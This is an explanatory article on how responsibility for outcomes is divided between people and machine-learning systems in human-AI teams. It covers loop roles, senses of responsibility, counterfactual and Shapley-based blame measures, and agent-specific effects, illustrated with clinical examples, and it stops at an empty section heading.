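# Dividing responsibility for decisions between people and machine learning in human-agent teams

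## What does it mean to say who made a decision?

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose actions jointly produce a decision or a result. The AI systems usually rely on machine learning, which means that engineers fit them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. They supply a machine output, such as a score, a label, a recommendation, a plan or a proposed action, and a person does something with it. If the result is bad, an investigator or a court will want to know whose decision it was. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have offered answers that are hard to compare because they often address different questions.

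The teams also differ a good deal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five clusters and doubted that findings carry over from one cluster to another. Researchers have used the same label for a person working with a facial recognition system to control entry to a building and for two people working with an AI on an aerial photography mission.

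In an invented case, a hospital uses a system that processes a patient's record and recommends drug A or drug B. The clinician may accept the recommendation or override it, replacing it with another choice. The system recommends drug A, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient suffers a serious injury. Real tools come close to this case. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) describe one they are developing for people with type II diabetes. It classifies a patient as being at high or low risk of developing a further condition, or of having an event such as a heart attack, within six months. The clinician may disregard the rating.

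The simplest answer to who decided on drug A is the clinician, who signed the prescription. But somebody, probably at the software company, had already decided that the screen would offer only two drugs and that "no drug yet" would not be an option. A nurse gave the injection, and several people, some of them outside the room, could have stopped it. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the radiologist can override a single wrong output, a safety officer reviews patterns across many cases, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

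The question "who decided?" does not distinguish between framing the options, choosing one, acting on the choice and being able to stop the action. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), who assessed a recruitment tool for a municipality, make a similar point about hiring. The question of why a candidate was rejected concerns the whole process, including its acceptance criteria, the competition and the human decisions, so inspecting the algorithm will not answer it.

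### The stages of a joint decision

Research on automation offers a standard way to take a decision apart. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions: getting information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. A designer can automate each one to a different extent, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at the next. In the clinician case the division might run like this:

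| Stage | If it falls to the clinician | If it falls to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Takes a history, orders tests | Extracts medicines and test results from the record |
| Analysing it | Judges how this patient would respond to each drug | Predicts the response to each drug |
| Choosing | Picks drug A or drug B | Selects drug A, as a recommendation or outright |
| Acting | Signs the order and sees that the patient gets the drug | Sends the order to the pharmacy or starts a pump |

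Much medical AI has stayed in the top row. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of AI for compiling a patient's list of medicines, spotting discrepancies between lists and resolving them. The AI only gathered information in 92 of the studies and also compared lists in the other two. None of the studies had the AI choose what to do about a discrepancy. The search ended in June 2024, and all but one of the studies developed models on existing data without testing them with users, so these figures describe research more than current hospital practice.

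Even when a person makes the final choice, a machine that narrows the options makes part of the decision. If the machine drops a medicine from the list, the clinician chooses freely between the two that remain, but both may be wrong.

### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe these arrangements by saying whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop can stop the machine, which otherwise proceeds. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this as a causal difference, comparing the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. It uses two neighbouring levels of a well-known scale of automation as an example. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. The person's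 causal role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale presents the change as one more step in machine authority.

The difference matters in practice when the clinician does nothing. If the hospital has put the clinician in the loop and the clinician is distracted, the patient gets no drug. If the distracted clinician is instead on the loop and the pump starts after ten minutes, the patient gets drug A.

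A clinician who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it is still in the loop, since no drug goes out without the click. Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight, which by their definition requires a person who is prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a particular process, so the same clinician could be in the loop for the choice of drug and on the loop for the pump's hourly adjustments of the dose.

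Usage is looser than these definitions. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, call a system "human-in-the-loop" when the model sends only its uncertain cases to a human reviewer and its confident outputs become final without review. By Baum and Laux's test, nobody is in the loop for those confident outputs. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the metaphor for deployed decision systems. They observe that a colleague who keeps you in the loop is giving you information, while a control loop carries instructions back to a machine. They add that a vendor can exploit the confusion by advertising a "human in the loop" whose presence has no evident effect. Their complaint seems right about the phrase on its own, but it is weaker once somebody has specified what happens when the person does not respond.

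### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" has several meanings, so knowing who did what at each stage is not enough to establish who is responsible. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and examine each part. The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be something the machine produced or failed to produce, something a person or institution decided, did or failed to do, or a consequence such as an injury. A clinician can therefore be responsible for not checking the record without being responsible for the injury. For "is responsible for", they adapt four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

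Causal responsibility requires the least. A must be a cause of O, but need not be the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The recommendation, the prescription and the patient's physiology could all count as causes under this test.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a clinician's duty to check a recommendation before acting on it. On this account, an AI system can have a task but no moral or legal duty. Porter and colleagues add that a reasonable assignment of role responsibility should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a hospital allows five minutes per patient but expects clinicians to check every recommendation fully, the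 duty it assigns is arguably not achievable.

Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can require A to pay, repair or undergo punishment. Negligence is the main route to compensation in common law countries. The injured patient must show that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

If A is morally responsible for an outcome, it is fitting to blame or praise A for it. According to Porter and colleagues, the outcome counts as A's doing if A caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A deserves blame for it only if A also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. They argue that AI systems can be neither liable nor morally responsible, because such systems are not legal persons and cannot choose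 to act differently. Researchers disagree about whether excluding AI systems can create a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

According to Porter and colleagues, a party must have caused a harm to be liable or morally responsible for it, but causing the harm is not sufficient for either. Ryan and colleagues note an exception for liability, since the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for harm it did not help cause. For example, a hospital may have to pay for a clinician's negligence simply because it is the employer.

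### What would have happened otherwise

To find out whether the clinician made a difference, one needs a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such statements in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), its core is that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis later extended the idea to absences, so that a gardener's failure to water the plants can cause their death. This matters here because people often blame clinicians who work with AI for failing to act.

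A structural causal model turns counterfactuals into calculations. It has variables, an equation for each variable that depends on others, and background factors whose values come from outside the model. An arrow runs from one variable to another when the first appears in the equation for the second. The clinician case needs three variables:

```
Machine output (M)  →  Clinician's choice (C)  →  Outcome (Y)
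```

Let M be 1 if the system recommends drug A and 0 if it recommends drug B. Let C be 1 if the clinician prescribes A and 0 if they prescribe B. Let Y be 1 if the patient suffers the injury and 0 otherwise. To work out what would have happened if the clinician had overridden the system, we replace the equation for C with C = 0, keep the other equations and recalculate Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this an intervention. It can affect only the variables that follow C along the arrows, so the system would still have recommended drug A.

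The case has three versions. In the first, the clinician follows whatever the system recommends (C = M), and drug A injures this patient while drug B would not (Y = C). In the second, drug A again injures the patient and drug B would not, but the clinician had already chosen drug A and would have prescribed it whatever the system recommended (C = 1). In the third, the clinician follows the system again, but the patient has a kidney disease, missing from the record, that makes both drugs harmful (Y = 1).

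| Version | Had the system recommended B | Had the clinician overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows the system; only A is harmful | No injury | No injury |
| Clinician had already settled on A; only A is harmful | Injury | No injury |
| Clinician follows the system; both drugs are harmful | Injury | Injury |

In all three versions, the hospital's log would show that the machine recommended drug A, the clinician prescribed it, and the patient was injured. In the first version, a different recommendation or a different choice by the clinician would have prevented the injury. In the second, only a different choice by the clinician would have prevented it, and in the third, neither would have. Telling the versions apart takes evidence from outside the log, such as a note the clinician wrote before seeing the recommendation, or medical knowledge of how the two drugs affect the kidneys.

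Real cases also involve chance, which the model represents through the background factors. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin give the standard method. One first uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background factors. For example, a patient who was injured on drug A is probably someone whom drug A harms. One then changes an equation and recomputes, which gives the answer as a probability.

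In the third version, the clinician can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose the clinician had a duty to check the recommendation against the record and didn't. The clinician clearly had a role responsibility and breached it. But the check would have found nothing, and an override would have led to the same injury, so a negligence claim based on the missed check should fail on causation. It is harder to say whether the prescription itself caused the injury. It made no difference to whether the patient was injured, but it passes the NESS test because drug A and the disease together were enough to cause the injury and the disease alone was not. Such disagreements are one reason researchers have proposed formal degrees of causal responsibility.

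The reverse is also possible. Suppose the clinician in the first version had made every available check and could not have foreseen that drug A would cause harm. The clinician's choice would still have made the difference between injury and no injury, but the clinician would have broken no duty.

### The people behind the machine output

Nothing points into M in the diagram because the modeller stopped there, not because the machine's part began with the machine. The modeller could always add variables further back, and in the clinician case most of them would stand for things people did.

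The diabetes tool that Ryan and colleagues describe was trained on a database of patient records. Many clinical staff, most of them unknown to the developers, kept those records at different clinics over many years. Some groups of patients are poorly represented in the database, and careful curation can only partly correct this. The tool's output also depends on the threshold the developers choose. A patient with a predicted risk of 18% is "high" risk if the cut-off is 15% and "low" risk if it is 20%. Ryan and colleagues drew on national clinical guidelines to separate high from low risk, so the guideline writers also influenced the output.

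The interface affects the clinician's choice directly, without changing the machine output. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) gives an example from tutoring software, where showing a hint by default after repeated errors shifts control towards the system, while requiring the learner to ask for it leaves more of the decision with the learner. A prescribing screen with drug A already ticked would presumably affect a clinician in much the same way.

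Some of these choices can still be changed after the hospital has installed the system. Baum and Laux count a person as being on the loop if they set limits in advance, see how the system behaves and revise those limits, even if they never look at an individual case. A manager who can move the risk threshold after a run of injuries is on the loop in this sense, and may have influenced this patient's treatment more than the clinician did.

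Clinicians still tend to bear the consequences. Ryan and colleagues examined what could go wrong with their diabetes tool, and many of the remedies they listed for a wrong or conflicting prediction fell to the clinician, such as talking to the patient, consulting the tool's explanation and putting clinical expertise first. They concluded that the tool, which was meant to reduce the clinician's burden of risk, might add to it, and that the clinician could become a "liability sink", the person who takes the blame for shortfalls that began with others.

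## Did the person or the machine cause a given outcome?

Lawyers and philosophers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Suppose a clinician prescribes whatever drug a system recommends, the system recommends drug A, and only drug A would harm the patient. Under this test, the recommendation and the prescription both caused the injury, because changing either one would have prevented it.

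The test runs into trouble when either party's error was enough on its own to cause the outcome. Suppose a hospital pharmacy gets urgent drugs to patients quickly by releasing a drug as soon as either the prescribing system or the clinician approves it. Both approve a drug that injures the patient. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released the drug. Neither approval therefore passes the test, even though the patient would have been unharmed if both had refused.

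### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, dealt with such cases by loosening the test. On their account an act can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change to the other facts. The more changes this takes, the lower the act's degree of responsibility:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)
```

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the actor's choice. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

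Two hypothetical hospitals have different rules for releasing a drug from the pharmacy. The first requires approval from both the system and the clinician, while the second requires approval from either one. In each hospital, the system and the clinician both approve the drug, and it injures the patient.

| Pharmacy's rule | Other changes needed (N) | Clinician's score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
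| Both must approve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either approval is enough | 1 (the other party refuses) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores sum to 2 under one rule and to 1 under the other, so they are not percentages of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, each voter scores 1/6, because five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six people who voted for the winner scores 1.

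A party's score can therefore fall even when its conduct stays the same. If the hospital lets a third approver release drugs without the others' approval, and all three approve the harmful drug, each scores 1/3.

The scores under the two pharmacy rules are reversed for failures to act. Suppose the patient urgently needs a drug and neither party approves it. If both must approve, the clinician's approval alone would not have released the drug, so each omission scores 1/2. If either approval is enough, each omission scores 1. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) applied the measure to plans that fail because agents leave tasks undone. They used a later version of the definition, in which two omissions can together be the cause, each forming part of it. If a plan needs two tasks and nobody performs either, each omission again scores 1/2.

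The score also depends on how the modeller describes the case. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw, the two throws are interchangeable and each scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw then scores 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out the possibility that Billy throws and misses. In a hospital, the same difference would arise between a log that shows only that there were two orders for a drug and one that also shows which order started the pump.

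Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model better represents what happened. That seems right for an investigator with good records, but in a dispute over money, each side has an incentive to propose the model that suits it.

The measure also ignores how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Each person scores 1/2, though many people would hold the first more responsible. Weighting the variables fixes this by giving scores of 0.9 and 0.1, but there is no obvious way to weight a recommendation against a prescription. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

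### What the actor could have known

The degree of responsibility is calculated from the actual facts, including facts that nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the actor considered possible. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

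Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, took a different route. Their degree of blameworthiness starts from how far an action raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative, given what the actor believed. It then applies a discount for what the alternative would have cost:

```
blameworthiness = [P(harm if act) − P(harm if alternative)]
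                  × (K − extra cost of alternative) / K
```

If the alternative would not have lowered the probability of harm, the first bracket counts as 0. If the alternative would have cost less, the extra cost counts as 0. K is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an extra cost reduces the score. The actor's overall score is the highest score given by any alternative.

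Suppose a clinician believes that accepting a recommendation unchecked carries a 5% risk of harm and that a five-minute check would cut the risk to 1%. The difference in risk is 0.04. If K is 20 minutes, the discount factor is 15/20 and blameworthiness is 0.03. If K is 6 minutes, the factor is 1/6 and blameworthiness drops below 0.007. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that K will depend on the situation and that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. In a busy clinic, the choice of K could affect the clinician's blameworthiness more than anything the clinician did.

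Blame also depends on which beliefs the formula uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it. He is blameless if judged by his own beliefs, so they would use the probabilities he should have had. The formula works with either set, so a hospital would have to decide, for example, whether to judge a clinician by the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure or by the error reports that had reached the ward.

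The formula does not depend on whether anyone was actually hurt, so a clinician who skips the check is equally blameworthy whether or not the patient comes to harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, alongside actual causation and intention, and not as a measure of who caused a particular injury.

The formula works poorly for groups. In the pharmacy example, a drug is released if either the clinician or the system approves it. If the clinician is sure that the system will approve, the clinician's own approval adds nothing to the probability of harm, so the clinician's blameworthiness is zero. If the system's operator is equally sure that the clinician will approve, the operator's blameworthiness is zero too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognized this problem themselves, using the example of fishermen who each expect the others to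 overfish. Each fisherman then has little blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock, even though together they could have prevented it.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses a starker example, in which two assassins shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, yet both seem clearly responsible. Beckers would require people to minimise the probability of the harm and, where possible, the probability that they themselves cause it. Refusing the drug would not have protected the patient, but the clinician would have avoided being a cause of the injury, so on this view approving it still counts against them.

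### Dividing a joint harm

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assess the blameworthiness of the group as a whole. They estimate how much its members could have lowered the probability of harm by coordinating, then reduce the blame according to how hard coordinating would have been. For example, a group of fishermen with no common language has little blameworthiness because they would have found it very hard to agree on a limit on their catch, whereas a group that could easily have agreed has a lot.

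They then divide the group's total among its members under three conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Renaming the members must not change anyone's share. And if a member adds at least as much to every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, that member's share must be at least as large. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds on joining the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

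An invented example shows the arithmetic. A hospital estimates the risk of injury in four situations:

| Who makes an error | Risk of injury |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% |
| The machine only | 6% |
| The human only | 4% |
| Both | 20% |

When both make an error, the risk is 18 percentage points above the 2% that patients face anyway. With two parties there are only two orders to average:

| Order | Machine adds | Human adds |
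|---|---|---|
| Machine's error first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Human's error first | 20 − 4 = 16 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

The machine's error alone would add 4 points, and the human's alone would add 2. The other 12 of the 18 points arise only when both errors occur, and the rule splits them equally. The machine's share is therefore 10 points and the human's is 8.

We can also start from how much risk each party could have prevented, as Friedenberg and Halpern do. Correcting only the machine's error would have lowered the risk by 16 points, correcting only the human's by 14, and correcting both by 18. If we ignore costs, averaging over the two orders of correction again gives 10 points to the machine and 8 to the human. The but-for effects of the two errors, 16 and 14, sum to 30 rather than 18 because each includes the 12 points of risk that arise only when both errors occur.

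These are shares of a risk, but an investigator usually starts from an injury that has already happened. Chockler and Halpern convert one to the other in the example of a farmer whose spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that it would not have happened without the spraying, so they put the damage at $100 if a cold costs $300. In the hospital, if 100 patients are exposed to both errors, about 20 suffer the injury, and 2 of those would have suffered it anyway. For any one of the 20, the machine's share is 50%, the human's is 40%, and the remaining 10% belongs to neither. The conversion assumes that an error never protects a patient who would otherwise have been hurt.

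The division is exact, but it depends on choices that the arithmetic cannot justify, such as splitting the combined effect equally. The Shapley value does not account for anyone's duties. If the hospital employed the human to catch the machine's errors, some people would assign most of the 12 points to the human, and others would assign them to the machine for making the error.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the machine errs only if a developer makes a mistake and a tester misses it. If the developer and the tester are counted as parties in place of the machine, they and the human get 6 points each. The human's share falls from 8 points to 6, although the human did nothing differently and the risks are the same. Many people typically contribute to a machine's output, so whoever lists the parties has considerable influence over the result.

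In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, one member's blameworthiness rises slightly as the group's falls. A committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone would have liked to see passed, and the members could have pressured one another to vote for it. Given one member's beliefs about how well that pressure works, the whole committee has a blameworthiness of 0.390 and the member has 0.073. If the member believes the pressure is less effective, the committee's figure drops to 0.317, as expected, but the member's rises to 0.079. When the group has weaker options, what one member could do alone may matter more.

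Some philosophers would reject any attempt to divide responsibility into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern cite D. E. Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew. No ingredient accounts for a definite amount of the flavour, because the flavour comes from how the ingredients combine. On that view, there may be no fact about how to divide the 12 points, and a rule that divides them anyway is a convention, though it could still be useful to an insurer who has to bill two parties.

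A recent extension, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026), uses an example with the same structure as the hospital one. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. One car has a 0.2 probability of failing to stop if it brakes, and the other has a 0.6 probability, so there is a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both brake. Neither brakes, and they collide. Mu and Najib leave the unavoidable 0.12 unassigned and divide the remaining 0.88 between the cars. The car with the better grip gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24, because braking by the first car would have reduced the chance of a crash more. If both cars had braked and still collided, each would have scored 0.

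By the same logic, a more capable machine would count as causing a larger share of the harm when it fails to act. That may be sensible for a car that did not brake, but it is more awkward as a general rule for teams, because the party that usually does most of the useful work also tends to do the most harm when it lapses.

### Comparing the team with the person alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin raise roughly this objection to Shapley shares, arguing that they assign more blame to the parties who contribute more to a task, which may not match people's intuitions about collaboration. They also object that earlier methods measure blame against actual probabilities, when an AI system should be judged by what a responsible system would be expected to know.

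Their alternative compares two ways of organising the work. In their human-in-the-loop arrangement, the human sees only the cases that the model flags as uncertain. In the other, the human decides every case. The blameworthiness of adopting the human-in-the-loop arrangement is the amount by which it raises the probability of a wrong decision, discounted for any savings. A particular error is avoidable if the human working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if not. They divide the inevitable errors according to whether the model flagged the case.

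To illustrate the method, they built a system for detecting pneumonia from a set of 5,863 chest X-rays. A fairly simple neural network read each image first and passed on the ones for which its estimated probability of pneumonia fell in a middle range. A stronger network, ResNet-18, played the human doctor. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the proportion of pneumonia cases found. It fell from 0.896 when the "doctor" read everything to 0.831 under the joint arrangement, and they treat this drop as the measure of blameworthiness. They sorted the errors as follows:

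| Type of error | Number | Whom Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The human |

By this count, the AI and the designers are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. The "doctor" would also have got more than half of those 156 cases wrong, so flagging them would not have prevented the errors. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that assigning responsibility this way may seem counterintuitive, but they argue that a responsible system should always consider the possible benefit of asking for help.

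That is a defensible standard, but they set it in advance rather than finding it in the data. In the X-ray study, it also means that the counterfactual doesn't affect who is held responsible. The standard assigns every error on an unflagged image to the AI and the designers, whether or not the "doctor" would have made it, and every error on a flagged image to the "doctor". Asking who made the final decision would have divided responsibility the same way.

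The counterfactual would matter if the model flagged a case for human review and its output then misled a reviewer who would have got the case right alone. This could happen in the general scheme, where the reviewer sees the model's output. The rule for avoidable errors would then blame the AI for not flagging the case, even though it had. The X-ray study has no errors of this kind, presumably because the second network read the image without using the first network's output. Real clinicians do react to what a machine shows them, and measuring how it affects outcomes through their reactions takes other methods.

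The study is therefore best read as a demonstration of a method for attributing errors. It included no people. A network played the doctor, and choosing a different one would have moved errors between the avoidable and inevitable rows. The study also uses the drop in F1 to measure blameworthiness, although its own definition requires the change in the probability of a wrong decision.

The other study by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin has a more basic problem. They took a set of school essays scored by two human raters and replaced one rater with the language model GPT-4. They then compared the new total scores with the original ones using quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. They subtracted the result, 0.478, from 1 to get a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522.

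This figure measures disagreement between raters, not whether GPT-4 or the remaining human was further from a fair grade, or whether any pupil was worse off. It treats the original human scores as the truth, so every departure from them counts as a fault in the new arrangement. And since the statistic can go down to −1, "blameworthiness" calculated this way could reach 2, even though it was originally defined as a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

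### Rerunning the failure

Much of the newest work concerns AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and often pass work to one another. Developers can rerun these systems, so they can test a counterfactual directly instead of reasoning about it. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a but-for test that replaces one step of a failed run with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. Like any but-for test, it will miss two errors that were each enough to cause the failure.

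*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that resamples steps to see how the range of outcomes shifts, and estimates the Shapley value where steps interact. With two parties, one can check every combination by hand, but according to *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), exact degrees of responsibility are intractable to calculate in practice, although sampling can approximate them.

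The most ambitious successor to Chockler and Halpern's measure is a system that Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed for factories and warehouses where AI planners, robots and human supervisors send one another commands. It works in stages:

1. Each party signs its commands and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
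2. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a machine that was already locked out.
3. It grades the remaining commands, and any required action that nobody took, by a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula. Two commands that were each sufficient get 1/2 each, and the grades need not sum to 1.
4. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, to confirm that the accident becomes less likely.
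5. It checks separately whether each party broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

The last stage, the check on duties, matters because a party can cause harm without being at fault. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs a machine to issue a harmful command only when an innocent colleague's message is present. The colleague's routine message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a grade of 1, and only the check on duties shows that the colleague is not at fault.

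Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, and planted some of the faults themselves. In 138 of 145 failures, the joint causes were a model that got the answer wrong and the model that was supposed to combine the answers properly. Du and Chen had expected joint causes to be rare. A method that names a single culprit would have missed one of the two causes in each of those 138 failures. In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, even though the instructions let them answer "none".

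They also report that their system's verdicts had an average error of 0.159, against 0.223 for a Shapley division. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because they defined the correct verdict using Chockler and Halpern's degrees together with the registered duties, and some of the Shapley division's error comes from measuring something different. Even so, the Shapley division was more accurate than their system when they used the weakest of the three language models they tried.

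They also found that changing the standard of duty while keeping the causal facts fixed changed who was found culpable in 69.8% of incidents. Better causal analysis cannot settle those cases, because the disagreement is about what each party ought to have done. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that software that traces who contributed what to joint work can show where the AI's influence entered, but cannot settle who is responsible if the resulting judgment causes harm.

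Methods that rely on rerunning events are harder to apply to the human members of a team. Du and Chen's exact guarantees assume that every component can be run again under identical conditions, and their live tests involved only language models. A rerun can insert the "halt" command that a human supervisor failed to send and show what the machines would have done next, but it cannot show whether the supervisor would have sent the command after seeing a different warning.

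## How much of a machine's effect runs through the person's reaction to it?

Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician accepts the recommendation and the patient dies. The patient would probably have survived if the system had recommended treatment E. This could be because E was the better treatment, or because E was so plainly unsuitable that the clinician would have overridden it and prescribed something that worked. Either way, the recommendation of C counts as a cause of the death under the but-for test, but in the second case it would be odd to fault the system for not having made a worse recommendation.

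Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They start from the total counterfactual effect, which measures how far a different action would have changed the outcome of a case that has already happened:

```
total counterfactual effect of recommending E
   = P(patient survives if the system recommends E, given what happened)
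     − (1 if the patient actually survived, 0 if not)
```

Here the patient died, so the total effect is the probability that recommending E would have led to survival. It includes everything that would have followed, such as E's effect on the patient's body, the clinician's reaction and the system's own later recommendations. The agent-specific effect is the part that passes through the later choices of whichever agents the investigator picks, and is called the clinician-specific effect if that agent is the clinician.

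### Three imagined worlds

To calculate the clinician-specific effect, the investigator imagines three versions of the case:

1. The system recommends E, and events take their course. The investigator notes everything the clinician does.
2. The system recommends C, and events take their course. The investigator notes everything the system recommends afterwards. For a case that has already happened, this is simply the record.
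3. The system recommends C and then repeats its later recommendations from the second world. The clinician, however, does what they did in the first world, as if reacting to E.

The clinician-specific effect is the probability of survival in the third world, minus 1 if the patient actually survived or 0 if not. The investigator needs the third world because it keeps the clinician's reaction to E while removing E itself. This makes it artificial, since the clinician reacts to a recommendation that the system never made.

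All three worlds share the same background factors, so the patient's constitution and luck are the same in each. A computer draws a set of background factors consistent with the record, runs the first world to get the clinician's actions, and then runs the third to get the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each effect and counted how often the outcome changed.

In an invented example with a single decision, if the system had recommended treatment E, the clinician would have overridden it half the time with a treatment that works 90% of the time. The other half of the time, the clinician would have accepted E, which works 30% of the time.

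| Clinician's reaction to E | Probability | Survival in the first world | Survival in the third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Accepts | 0.5 | 0.3 (patient gets E) | 0 (patient gets C, which failed) |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Recommending E has a total effect of 0.60, of which 0.45 runs through the clinician's reaction and only 0.15 reflects E's superiority to C. An investigator who knew only the total might conclude that E was a good recommendation, although it fails in seven out of ten patients. If E never worked, the total effect would still be 0.45.

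The system and its designers may still be responsible when the clinician-specific effect is large, because C may have looked so plausible that the clinician didn't think of the treatment that works 90% of the time.

### Why tracing paths is not enough

For a single decision, an older method gives the same answer, 0.45. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out path-specific effects, which are the parts of an effect that travel along chosen arrows in a causal diagram. Here, the investigator would block the arrow from the recommendation to the patient, so that the clinician reacts to E but accepting the recommendation still delivers C.

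But treating sepsis takes many rounds, and the system may make a second recommendation once the patient's condition has changed. To keep the system's later behaviour out of the calculation, the investigator has to hold the second recommendation at what it actually was. The clinician then reacts to that recommendation instead of the one that would have followed E, so the calculation leaves out part of the clinician's reaction.

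Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a clinician who ignores the system's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. E might have changed the patient's condition after the first round, and therefore whether the clinician took over in the second. But the path-specific effect is always zero for this clinician, because blocking the arrow from the first recommendation to the patient also stops E from changing the patient's condition.

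Reopening that arrow causes the opposite error. A clinician who never overrides the system can get a positive score, because the calculation counts some of E's direct effect on the patient as coming through the clinician. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors by taking the clinician's reactions from a world where the system recommends E and using them in a world where it recommends C. This involves three worlds, whereas an ordinary path-specific effect compares only two.

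### The sepsis simulation

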